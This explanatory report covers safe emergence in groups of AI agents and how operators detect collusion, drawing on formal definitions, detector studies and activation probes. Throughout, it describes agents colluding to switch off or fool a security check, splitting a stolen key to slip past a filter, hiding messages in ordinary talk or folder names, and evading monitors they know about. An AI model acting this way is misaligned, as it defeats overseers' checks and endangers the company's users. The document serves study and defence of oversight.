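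One-way connections are more realistic. An operator can build a chain in which each agent passes its work forward and gets nothing back, and ordinary software can enforce this without trusting the models to comply. But agents that review or correct each other's work need replies, and a shared file store can create feedback even if the design includes only one-way connections. The condition that values add up is harder to meet, since when agents share a budget, a code repository or limited computing power, one agent's actions affect the value of another's.

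Nobody seems to have counted how many deployed groups satisfy any of these conditions. The best candidates are narrow systems, such as a pair in which one agent reads invoices and can send only a date and an amount to a second agent, which can't reply. Software outside the models can reject anything in the wrong format, although even a date could carry a little hidden information. At the other extreme, the company's 200 coding agents write to each other in ordinary language, run their own programs and share file storage, so their individual test results can't establish that the group is safe. Those tests are still worth running, because an agent that can do harm alone can usually also do it in a group.

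## How could safe emergence be defined formally?

Since tests on single agents can't establish that a group is safe, a definition of safe emergence has to refer to the group as a whole. It should allow unplanned teamwork but exclude joint behaviour that harms the people the agents work for. No agreed definition exists. The Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund work on formal definitions of collective agency and emergent goals. It says that several existing proposals need more observations and interventions than is feasible, or rest on simplified descriptions that are hard to apply to a real group.

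A formal definition could start from four ideas in computer science and information theory: a rule that the group can never break, a comparison with agents that can't communicate, a condition on sets of runs, and a measure of synergy. Three groups of ten agents at the invented software company serve as test cases. Each agent prepares one program for release, and a slow security check should run on every program first.

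- In the *team*, one agent finds a way to speed up the check and leaves a note about it in the shared file store. The other nine follow the note.
- Among the *colluders*, one agent finds four lines of code that switch the check off, and leaves a note on how to use them without anybody noticing. The other nine follow the note.
- The *copies* never read each other's notes. They all run on one model, and each switches the check off because that model tends to find the same shortcut.

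The team and the colluders communicate in the same way, and the colluders and the copies produce the same ten unchecked programs. So neither the pattern of messages nor the outcome alone is enough to tell the three groups apart.

### A rule that no reachable state breaks

An *invariant* is a rule that holds in every state a system can reach. For a group of agents, this means the joint state: what each agent is doing and remembers, plus the contents of everything they share. Let s₀ be the starting state, and let Reach(s₀) contain every joint state that the agents can get to from it. The group is safe if

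Rule(s) holds for every s in Reach(s₀)

Nobody could check these states one by one. Even a description that records only whether each of the company's 200 agents has read a certain note has 2²⁰⁰ joint states, a number with 61 digits. Engineers instead prove that the rule holds at the start and that no single step can break it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain that this method suits *safety properties*, which forbid something bad that must show up within a finite time and that no later event can undo. "No unchecked program goes out" is a safety property. "The package store eventually answers every request" is not, because an answer could still come after any wait, but it would become one if the store had to answer within a minute.

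If the rule is that every released program has passed the check, the team obeys it and the other two groups break it. This definition gives the result the company wants without needing to mention emergence, since an unchecked program is equally dangerous whether the agents conspired or merely thought alike.

But the rule covers only the harm that somebody thought of. Suppose the colluders leave the check on and feed it a harmless dummy program, then release the real one. If the engineers wrote the rule as "the check has run before every release", it still holds in every reachable state, so their proof is correct but doesn't rule out the harmful release. Similarly, at OpenAI, a rule against network connections between sandboxes would have held throughout the first evening of the message board, because the agents were writing to each other in folder names. An operator can add a rule after each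 surprise, but that is too late to prevent the first occurrence. A rule broad enough to cover surprises in advance, such as "no agent writes anything that another can read", would also stop the agents from working as a team.

The proof is also harder to apply to language models, because it must cover every step an agent might take, and nobody can predict those steps from the model itself. The cautious solution is to assume that an agent may take any step its permissions allow, and to rely on ordinary software to block the rest. The proof then holds however the model behaves.

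### A comparison with agents that can't communicate

Another approach asks how much harm communication adds. The operator runs the group as usual, then runs the same agents on the same tasks with no way to reach each other. The group's emergence is safe if

P(harm | communication) ≤ P(harm | no communication) + ε

where P is a probability and ε is the extra risk the operator will accept, such as one percentage point.

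The team passes, and the colluders fail if most of them would have left the check on without the note. The copies also pass, because they do as much harm apart as together. That is correct as a result about emergence, but it would be a poor guide to safety, since ten unchecked programs still go out. An operator who adopts this definition also needs a limit on the harm itself.

To estimate the baseline on the right-hand side, the operator has to run all ten agents in isolation from one another, on the same tasks, and count how often the joint outcome occurs. The operator cannot calculate it by multiplying a single agent's rate, because copies that face the same task tend to choose alike. Suppose a lone agent switches off the check on one task in ten, and "harm" means that at least eight of the ten programs go out unchecked. This would happen about once in 2.7 million runs if the agents' choices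 were statistically independent, but once in ten runs if the copies always chose alike. Multiplying could therefore make the baseline far too low, and similar choices would be mistaken for coordination.

However, separating the agents also means that those that depend on others' fixes will get stuck. At OpenAI, agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to end up on the message board, so stuck agents may cause harm that normal work would not. This would raise the baseline and make a bad group look acceptable. Stuck agents may also release nothing, which would lower the baseline and make a good group look dangerous. Computing budgets can distort the comparison too. In Anthropic's search for security holes, the agents that could communicate used about four times as many tokens as those that couldn't.

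A less disruptive method keeps the file store but fills it with notes from an earlier, unrelated run, so the agents have as much to read but can't respond to each other. This isolates the effect of live exchange, but it would miss the colluders if the old notes happened to include their four lines.

For a guessing game, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used two substitutes that are easier to produce. One shuffles the agents' recorded moves, either among agents or in time, to show what the data would look like without coordination. The other simulates agents that follow a fixed strategy and ignore each other. Both work well for a game with numbers, but it is much less clear what a shuffled software project would be, or how a coding agent that ignored the other agents would behave.

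Rare harms also take many runs to measure. Suppose communication doubles the chance of some harm from 1 in 1,000 runs to 2 in 1,000. An operator would need about 23,500 runs of the whole group with communication, and the same number without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This is feasible for short simulated tasks, but not for agents that work for days.

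The comparison can also hide a harm even when the measurements are correct. Suppose agents reduce harm by three percentage points by reviewing each other's code, but increase it by two by colluding. The group passes because its net harm is one point lower than that of isolated agents. The operator would be right to prefer the group, but couldn't conclude that no agents are colluding. Measuring each kind of harm separately helps, but the operator then has to name the kinds in advance, as with an invariant.

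### A condition on sets of runs

Some requirements apply to the whole set of runs that a system could produce, rather than to each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on this set a *hyperproperty*, and a condition that each run meets or breaks by itself a *trace property*. If T is the set of possible runs, T satisfies a trace property P when P allows every run in T (T ⊆ P), and satisfies a hyperproperty H when H allows the set T as a whole (T ∈ H).

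Access control is a trace property, because each operation in a run either matches the agent's rights or doesn't. A limit on the package store's average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run doesn't break the limit if other runs are fast enough.

Hyperproperties can express that one agent's secrets have no influence on what another agent does. Return to agent A, which reads the customer database, and agent B, which posts public documentation. B may use public support tickets but nothing from customer records. In symbols:

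for all runs t and t′ in T: if tickets(t) = tickets(t′), then posts(t) = posts(t′)

In words, if two runs have the same public tickets, B must post the same things in both, even if the customer records differ. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a version that accounts for timing, in which B's posts must match up to and including the moment when something B is allowed to see first differs between the runs.

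Suppose B writes a page with an example order for 17 chairs. The company then repeats the run with the same tickets but a different customer record, and the example becomes an order for 42 chairs. Each page looks harmless by itself, but comparing them shows that customer data reaches the public.

As with McLean's two systems, the first run alone could not have shown this, because a secure system that always used 17 would have produced the same run. The same is true when a post contains a customer's full name. People call that a leak because they assume a different record would have put a different name in the post, so they are already comparing the actual run with an imagined one.

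Two runs are enough to prove a breach of this condition, but breaches of some other conditions need more. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret in k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never output all k, even across separate runs. If agents at the company leaked one share of a ten-share key in each run, the records of any nine runs would show no breach.

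Where a fixed number of runs can prove a breach, engineers can turn the problem back into one about invariants by running that many copies of the system side by side and treating them as a single larger system. To test B, the company would run the whole group twice in parallel, with the same tickets but different customer records, and check that the two public pages always match. Checking ordinary working sessions is harder. Finkbeiner describes monitors that store past runs and compare each new one with them, so the work grows with every session. Two real sessions also rarely have identical tickets, and the condition does not restrict the posts when the tickets differ.

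The condition as written is too strict for language models because they choose their words partly at random. B may post different examples in two runs even if A's records never reach it. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) illustrates the problem with a system that makes two independent binary choices, one secret and one public. The public choice reveals nothing about the secret one, but it can differ between runs, so the strict condition fails.

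Generalized noninterference, one of the secrecy requirements that McLean studied, avoids this problem. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public behaviour of the other. The system with four runs satisfies it. However, *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) points out that any set of runs that violates this requirement can be extended to one that satisfies it by adding the missing runs. An operator therefore can't prove a breach from any finite number of recorded runs, because a missing run might not have happened yet.

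The weaker requirement also ignores probability. If B posts "17" in 99% of runs with one customer record and in 1% with another, both results are possible with both records, and B passes. Anybody who reads the post can still guess the record almost every time. An operator can close this gap by limiting how far the probabilities may differ:

|P(post | record r) − P(post | record r′)| ≤ δ

for every possible post and every pair of records r and r′, with the tickets fixed and δ a small margin. Testing this takes many runs, as the comparison with isolated agents did. In a test, the operator could instead fix the agents' random choices, so that the same inputs always give the same output and the stricter condition applies again.

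Clarkson and Schneider use a pair of systems much like McLean's to show that removing behaviours can make a system insecure. If a system that might output anything loses every behaviour except copying the secret, its output reveals the secret, although it does nothing that it couldn't do before. Similarly, a group of agents that has passed a security test of this kind may fail it after an update that only makes the model more predictable. An invariant would still hold after such an update, because removing behaviours never breaks one.

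Which of the three groups pass depends on which influence the condition forbids. If it covers only customer records, all three pass, because the colluders never access a customer record. A better condition would allow an agent's decision to run the check to depend on its task but not on other agents' notes. The team runs the check with or without the notes, and the copies skip it either way, so both pass. Only the colluders fail, because they run the check when they don't have the notes and skip it when they do. This approach comes closest of the four to defining collusion.

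Somebody still had to think of the check. Without it, the operator would have to forbid one agent's notes from influencing another's actions at all, which would also prevent the agents from working as a team. The condition also misses collusion that needs no messages. For example, a reviewing agent that approves everything to keep the success rate high meets the condition, because its verdict doesn't depend on what it reads.

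### Synergy

*Synergy* is information about an outcome that several agents' actions carry jointly and none carries alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose it as a test for emergence. If X₁ and X₂ are the actions of two agents and Y is an outcome that matters to the task, the pair's behaviour counts as emergent only if

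Syn(X₁, X₂; Y) > 0

The unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the clearest example, *exclusive or*, two agents each produce a 0 or a 1 at random, and the output is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the output is 0 half the time and learning it is worth one bit. An observer who sees only that agent 1 produced a 0 is left with the top two rows, where the output is 0 once and 1 once. The observer knows no more about the output than before. The same happens with a 1, and with agent 2. But an observer who sees both agents knows the row, and so the output. With I for the information that actions give about the output:

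I(X₁; Y) = 0, I(X₂; Y) = 0, I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1

To get from these figures to synergy, Riedl and Rosas split the joint information into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

*Redundant* information (Red) is available from either agent. *Unique* information (Un₁ and Un₂) is available from only one of them. Agent 1 alone provides Red + Un₁, and agent 2 alone provides Red + Un₂. Both sums are 0 here and no part can be negative, so Red, Un₁ and Un₂ are all 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

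Other cases have no single answer, because there are three equations and four unknowns, and researchers disagree about how to define redundancy. Suppose a program is released only if two reviewing agents both approve it, and each approves half the time, independently of the other. Their decisions together provide 0.81 bits of information about whether the program is released, and each decision alone provides 0.31. The synergy is 0.31 bits under a method that Riedl and Rosas work through, but 0.5 bits under a simpler one that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts. Riedl and Rosas accept that no method is best for every purpose and ask researchers to report which one they used.

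If two agents always produce the same bit and that bit is the output, either agent reveals everything and the second adds nothing, so there is one bit of redundancy and no synergy. Zero synergy fits the copies, but the team and the colluders also score zero, because in each group all ten agents end up doing the same thing. A convention like the letter M in the naming game scores zero too, once everybody has adopted it. Synergy measured on the agents' final actions misses coordination in which agents follow one another. It appears only when agents do different things that fit together.

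When synergy does appear, it doesn't show whether the result is harmful. Suppose two agents have stolen an access key and want to get it past a filter. For each bit of the key, one agent posts a random bit, and the other posts the exclusive or of that bit and the key bit. Each agent's posts look like noise, but anyone who combines them can recover the key. Now suppose the company protects its key by splitting it between two agents in the same way, so that neither can leak it alone. The synergy is one bit per bit of key in both cases. The two cases differ in who should be able to read the key, and X₁, X₂ and Y don't include that information.

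### What Riedl measured

Riedl looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs. If all ten lower their guesses by five, the total falls by 50 and probably ends up too low, so they all raise them again.

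Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and a suggestion to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer. The third condition kept the characters and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

One measure took the agents in pairs and estimated how much their current guesses jointly predicted about their next ones, beyond what either guess predicted alone. The other used the group's error V, the difference between the total and the target:

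S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

The first term measures how well the group's error predicts its own next value. The sum adds up how well each agent's guess Xₖ predicts that next value on its own. A positive S suggests that the group as a whole contains information that its members lack. If S is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information up to ten times.

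Riedl reports signs of synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence is uneven. On the group-error measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups showed a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce, so the finding rests on statistics pooled across hundreds of groups. On the pair measure, the effect was significant in 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups, but in only 18% of the groups whose agents were told to think about others.

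Agents in those groups also took on the most stable roles, and theirs was the only one of the three conditions in which the guesses of any three agents together helped to predict the group's next error. Three agents predicted it no better than the best two of them, so Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with one another rather than to synergy among three. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better, which suggests that agents have to share an aim as well as divide the work.

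The choice of baseline could reverse the result. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three bands instead of two and tried two baselines for removing behaviour that needs no coordination. With each agent's trend over time subtracted, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the third condition did not. With the behaviour of simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint subtracted, only the third condition showed synergy. Riedl considers the second baseline stricter. A claim of coordination is therefore of little use to an operator unless it specifies the baseline.

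The plain groups matter most for security. Their agents were copies of one model, had identical instructions and could not message each other. They still scored above zero, apparently because random variation in their answers made their guesses diverge while they all reacted to the same feedback. Riedl and Rosas argue that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can only be redundant, but copies of a language model are rarely perfectly synchronised. A positive score is therefore not evidence that agents communicated or intended to.

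Riedl and Rosas also note that the full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more agents, so researchers fall back on pairs, small subsets or summary scores. Measuring pairs misses anything that takes three agents. For example, if the thieves split their key among three agents, any two of them together would give 0 bits about it. Riedl's results also come from a single game, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour.

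### Limiting the damage instead

An operator can avoid defining emergence altogether by limiting what the group could do at its worst. Let Allowed be the set of everything that all the agents' permissions together let them do, in any order and combination. Let L(a) be the loss from a course of action a, and let B be the largest loss the company is willing to risk. The requirement is

L(a) ≤ B for every a in Allowed

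If each of 200 agents can spend $50 a day, the group can lose at most $10,000 a day. If they all draw on one account with a daily limit of $2,000, the worst case is $2,000, however they coordinate. Calculating this worst case requires no probabilities, baseline or guess about the agents' intentions. The operator has to calculate the limit for the whole group, because limits on individual agents miss some losses, such as a leak that needs one agent to read the data and another to post it.

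Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to a similar change in computer security, which moved from removing malicious software after infection towards *least privilege* (giving each program only the access it needs) and *default deny* (blocking anything not explicitly allowed). They want designers to build such limits into agent systems from the start, alongside continuous monitoring.

The company could make the release server run the security check itself, on the exact file it is about to publish, and give agents no other way to publish. The colluders' four lines, a dummy program and the copies' shortcut would then have no effect, so the company wouldn't have to know which of the three groups it was dealing with. But the team's faster check would also be of no use until a person had reviewed it and installed it on the server.

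The limit is also only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of what Allowed contains, as the folders in OpenAI's package store showed. Some losses have no obvious ceiling. A stolen login can cause as much damage as the account's access permits, and in July the accounts belonged to another company, whose losses OpenAI could not cap through its own permissions.

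## What signs distinguish a compromised group from an ordinary team?

A systematic search of somebody's service, contact between agents that should be working separately, and results that the agents' tasks don't explain are better signs of a compromised group than coordination alone, which doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary team. The signs a defender can look for depend on its access. A company under attack may see only the requests that reach its servers. The agents' operator can also see its own logs and messages, and a developer that runs its own models can examine the models' internals.

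A detector turns this evidence into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its *detection rate* is the share of compromised runs that set off the alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest runs that do. Researchers also report *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen compromised run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even if few attacks would set off an alarm at a practical threshold.

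### Requests that reach a service

The older methods come from the fight against *botnets*, networks of infected computers under one operator's control. Each infected machine may send little traffic, but machines that receive commands from the same source tend to contact it at similar times and then do similar things. Investigators of coordinated social media accounts also look for suspiciously similar behaviour among supposedly independent accounts, such as repeatedly posting the same link within seconds of each other.

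Agents that divide up a search can instead overlap less than unconnected visitors would. Suppose a service holds 1,000 records and 100 unconnected visitors each look up three at random. Some will choose the same records, so together they will see about 259 different ones. A group of 100 agents that shares a list can avoid repeats and see 300.

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested whether a service can detect this kind of search when every request is valid and no client asks for much. The researchers simulated a city's online service, where an attacker could learn which ticket numbers exist, count permits by their first two characters, or read unnecessary technical details on a diagnostic page. The clients were scripts rather than language models, so groups could range from 10 to 10,000 clients. Each client made three requests, for a total of about 3.7 million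 requests across 440 test runs. The detectors could see when each request arrived, which client sent it, what it asked for and what kind of response it got, but not which clients were working together.

The detectors divide the requests into short windows of up to 64. The simplest one then combines six features of each window:

R = 0.18N + 0.22S + 0.20G + 0.15D + 0.15H + 0.10C

N measures how many of the requests are for something new, S how widely they range across the available records, and G how evenly they are spaced. D is the share that go to the diagnostic page, H measures how mixed the types of request are, and C reflects how much of the service the clients have covered. For example, an ordinary window with values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.5 and 0.1, in that order, would score 0.23. A systematic search with values of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, in the same order, would score 0.68.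 Anyone can check why a score is high, but Tavakkoli and colleagues don't claim that these weights are the best ones.

Another detector learns from examples. It fits one statistical model to windows of honest traffic and another to windows from two known types of attack, then calculates

Λ = log p(window | attack) − log p(window | honest)

A positive Λ means that the window looks more like the known attacks than like honest use. A slow search may never produce a window that is suspicious enough to set off an alarm, so a third detector keeps a running total, which can't fall below zero:

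Total now = max(0, previous total + Λ)

If every window of a slow search scores 0.5 and the threshold is 4, the alarm sounds after eight windows. Honest windows usually score below zero, which lowers the total. A fourth detector keeps a similar running total of a combined score that includes the six features, a version of Λ and a measure of how clients divide the service between them.

The researchers aimed for false alarms in about 1% of runs. To set the thresholds, they recorded the highest score in each of 299 honest runs and took the third-highest of these scores. They then tested the detectors on the two known types of attack and five new ones.

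| Detector | Known attacks detected (80 runs) | New attacks detected (200 runs) | False alarms (160 honest runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weighted features | 93.75% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Comparison with known attacks | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Running total of a similar comparison | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Running total of the combined score | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

In the new attacks, clients avoided the diagnostic page, imitated the habits of ordinary individual users, mixed in popular requests, slowed down, or hid among honest clients that outnumbered them four to one. These easy changes defeated a detector that had been perfect on known attacks. The running totals did better but still missed almost four in five of the new attacks.

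Larger groups were sometimes easier to detect. The running total of the combined score caught none of the attacks by 10 or 100 clients, 31% of those by 1,000 and 86% of those by 10,000. But its alarms were slow. Half came more than 35 seconds into the run, and 10,000 clients made all their requests in only about two minutes.

This test measures how well a detector recognises systematic searching, so even a perfect score would not show that the detector can tell a compromised group from an ordinary team. None of the four kinds of honest traffic involves clients that coordinate, and in one of the two known attacks the clients don't coordinate either. If the invented software company asked its agents to index a public archive, they might look much like the attackers.

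There is also a limit that no detector can beat. Suppose half of all runs are attacks, and let TV be the total variation distance between the traffic that attacks and honest use produce. This distance is 0 if the two produce the same traffic equally often and 1 if they never produce the same traffic. The highest possible accuracy is

½ (1 + TV)

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, even the best detector is right only 60% of the time, and if TV is 0, it does no better than chance. The defender then needs other evidence or has to reduce what the service reveals.

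### System logs

An operator has more evidence, including three kinds of log. *Application logs* record what agents ask their tools to do, *network logs* record which machines exchange data, and *system logs* record which programs start and which files change. ALTEDA, a detector that Tavakkoli and colleagues mention, links all three to detect threats in groups of language-model agents and trace the source of those threats. It doesn't read prompts or responses, which is useful if they contain customers' private information, and also means that disguising a message's wording does little to evade detection.

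In the example of the 60 coding agents that adopted a package, a log of who published and adopted it could not show what the package was for. Linked logs could show more. Suppose the application log records that an agent installed the package. A second later, the system log records a new program on that agent's machine, and a second after that, the network log records data going to an unknown address. Each entry could be innocent, but together they suggest that the package is sending data out. If the package switches off the security check, the system log will show that the check no longer runs. But if it only makes failing tests count as passes, it may leave the same logs as an honest repair.

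A detector can score a pattern in the logs by calculating how unlikely it would be if the agents acted independently. Suppose each of the company's 200 agents has a 1% chance of opening a given new folder within an hour. On average, two will open it, and the chance that eight or more do is about one in a thousand. A detector could therefore treat eight agents opening the folder as a sign of coordination. However, copies of one model may all open it because its name looks useful to them, and a legitimate team may open it because it contains the fix they need.

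Knowing which agents belong together matters as much as linking their logs. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites work by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. *Beyond Input Guardrails* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAScope, a system that reconstructs how meaning passes from one agent to another and joins scattered operations into continuous sequences. MAScope targets attacks such as instructions hidden in material that agents read, which can get past a filter on each agent's input.

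In the July 2026 incidents at both OpenAI and AISI, ordinary security monitoring detected some harmful activity but didn't show that agents were working together. A detector that linked each new folder in OpenAI's package store to the agents that later read its name might have revealed the group on the first evening.

### Who writes to whom, and what they write

A detector can treat a group of agents as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each message between them. The detector GUARDIAN models interactions as a graph that changes over time. Another, SentinelAgent, uses graphs of how agents interact during a task.

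A simple version could use past work to estimate how likely each agent is to write to each of the others in the next hour. If that probability is p, a message scores −log₂ p, so unusual contacts score higher. A message from a coding agent to its regular reviewer, with p at 0.8, scores 0.3, while one to an agent on an unrelated project, with p at 0.02, scores 5.6. The hour's total shows how unusual the group's behaviour is, and each agent's total shows which agents to investigate first.

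This would work best for agents like those at OpenAI, which had no legitimate reason to contact each other. But those agents began by creating folders rather than sending direct messages, so a graph of direct messages would have been empty. The operator has to add a line to the graph whenever one agent reads something that another wrote, and must know every place where this can happen. In a team that is allowed to communicate, new links could also come from an urgent repair involving agents that had never worked together. If the group was compromised from the start, its past behaviour is a bad standard for what is normal.

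Some evidence suggests that graph measures can make a detector worse. SwarmReconGuard includes a graph that connects clients to the parts of the service they request, and measures how evenly they cover the service and how far each client specialises. When Tavakkoli and colleagues removed these measures from the combined score (without the running total), detection rose from 8.2% to 28.9%, with one false alarm in 160 honest runs instead of none. This result concerns one set of measures on requests rather than messages, so it doesn't rule out graph methods in general. But it shows that a plausible sign of coordination may not help detection in practice.

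Reading agents' messages can help if they discuss their plans openly, as those on OpenAI's message board did. But agents may keep their plans out of the messages a monitor can read.

Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, one or more agents had secret instructions to get a worse option chosen. When there were several such agents, they also had a private channel. In 57% of the attempts, none of them argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. A language model that read the public discussion caught 25% of the attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

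The researchers also built what they regard as the best possible reader of the members' public positions, using labels for what every member argued in every round. It caught only 5% of attempts. They treat this as an upper bound on what a reader could find in the public record, but the language model caught more, so the text must have contained other useful clues. The language model still missed three in four attempts.

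Agents can also hide one message inside another. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) includes a blackjack game in NARCBench, its set of tests for collusion detectors. One agent counts the cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, using a code agreed in private. A second agent uses the count to decide how much to bet, while two honest agents play at the same table. Language models that read the conversation could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of this kind of code. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet examples of a different kind of collusion, it caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

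### Outcomes that the tasks don't explain

Hidden communication is useful only if it changes what somebody does. In the blackjack game, Rose and colleagues measured collusion by checking whether bets rose and fell with the card count. If they did, the agent placing them had probably learned the count. A single short game is weak evidence, because over eight hands the correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. An agent that kept its own count would show the same pattern, so the defender needs to know what each agent could have worked out alone.

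Anwar and colleagues (2026) propose detecting hidden communication by its effects. An operator could apply this by giving the same message to its intended recipient and to a similar agent outside the group. If the recipient then makes the right choice 90% of the time and the outsider only 50%, the message may contain something that the outsider can't read. But honest teammates also use shorthand that an outsider may not understand, so the comparison is only informative if the outsider has the same legitimate background.

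An operator can use a broader test that does not involve looking for messages. The operator lists the files, logins and access that each agent's task requires, then compares the lists with what the group has obtained. The score could be the number of items the tasks do not explain, with dangerous items weighted more heavily. For example, an agent told to break into a test program does not need a Hugging Face login. A sudden run of successes on the tasks that no model had ever solved would have been another warning.

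Some outcomes are suspicious because they are worse than they should be. Colosseum, a method that Rose and colleagues cite, measures collusion through *regret*, the gap between a group's result and the best it could have achieved. If agents spend $95,000 on supplies they could have bought for $80,000, their regret is $15,000. The gap might come from collusion with a supplier or from poor judgement, so an investigator would still have to find out who gained from it.

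Outcome checks can look far better in a test than they would in use. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that flagged any vote for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.99 for successful collusion, but it could detect nothing until the vote had taken place. In a second task, where agents reviewed code changes, honest agents also approved some bad changes, and the rule caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A real operator also may not know which option the colluders want, which the rule requires.

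An unexpected result may be good, such as a faster security check. To tell good results from harmful ones, the operator has to judge whether the agents were authorised to do what they did.

### Inside the models

A developer with access to a model can examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these activations. Researchers had already used probes to detect deception by single agents, and Rose and colleagues extended the approach to groups.

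They trained their probes on simulated committees with four members, two of which had instructions to collude. From the activations of colluding and honest members, the probe learns a direction d that best separates the two. If z stands for another agent's activations, adjusted to a common scale, that agent's score is

s = z · d

The detector then combines the members' scores into one score for the group. One method takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the two highest and subtracts the average of the rest. If four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 2.0 − 0 = 2.0. A third method measures how similar the agents' full sets of activations are, which may reveal a compromised group even if no member has a high score.

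The second method assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman adapted an older statistical method that doesn't need to know the number. For every possible set of suspects C, it calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the set. In the example, the best set of one scores 1.3, the best set of two scores 2.0 and the best set of three scores 1.4. The detector therefore reports 2.0 as the group's score and names the top two agents as suspects.

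For all four models that Rose and colleagues tested, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees like those in the training data. The best method for each model also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack game, though the probes were trained only on committees. Results were weaker on six other kinds of scenario, including sabotage of code reviews and manipulation of share prices, where the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. No method was best everywhere, which the researchers had expected because the right way to combine scores depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signs are.

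In all these tests, the agents had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried a setting where collusion could arise without them. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted the other's work anyway. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance at identifying these rounds, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. The agents' written explanations mentioned coordination in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded, so even a perfect detector of collusion might not have separated these rounds from the others.

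Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the gap arises because the probes mostly detect that an agent has been told to collude, whether or not it obeys. To test this, they added agents that refused the instruction to collude, and honest coordinators that had their own extra instructions and a private channel but used them for a legitimate purpose. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46) and only weakly separated colluders from honest coordinators (AUROC 0.60).

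A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step because the original code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 19% of agents that had no extra instructions. But it also flagged 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, so an operator could hardly use it to decide which teams to trust.

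Adding refusers and honest coordinators to the training data as negative examples greatly improved the results. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote. But when the researchers had the model reprocess the same public messages without the instructions and private messages, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from honest coordinators was only 0.61. Its training data included no inputs with that material missing, which may explain part of the drop.

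To look for signs of the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from honest coordinators somewhat better without the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.70. Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and honest coordinators were the hardest group to distinguish from colluders. The probe seems to respond more to private agreement than to a hidden harmful aim.

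A detector of instructions is still valuable because an outsider could plant an instruction in a file without the operator's knowledge, and a probe could reveal that an agent has read it. Probes may also detect some goals that no instruction mentions. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into a model, their strongest probe separated it from an honestly trained version with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the threshold set on earlier committees also flagged 21% of runs with the honest version. The model learned the goal from examples of instructed colluders, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes would detect a goal that agents developed through interaction.

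OpenAI's agents formed their group through interaction and discussed it openly, so a program that read their messages might have detected the group better than a probe. Another result from Mohsin and Rahman supports this. On recorded examples of collusion that arose without instructions and was discussed openly by the agents, their probe had an AUROC of 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89.

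Agents that know about a probe may also try to evade it. Mohsin and Rahman's detector caught 87% of attempts to collude under normal conditions, 71% when all agents knew that a monitor was reading their internal state, and 55% when colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the detector's threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to beat the probe could be harder to catch, but Mohsin and Rahman didn't test any.

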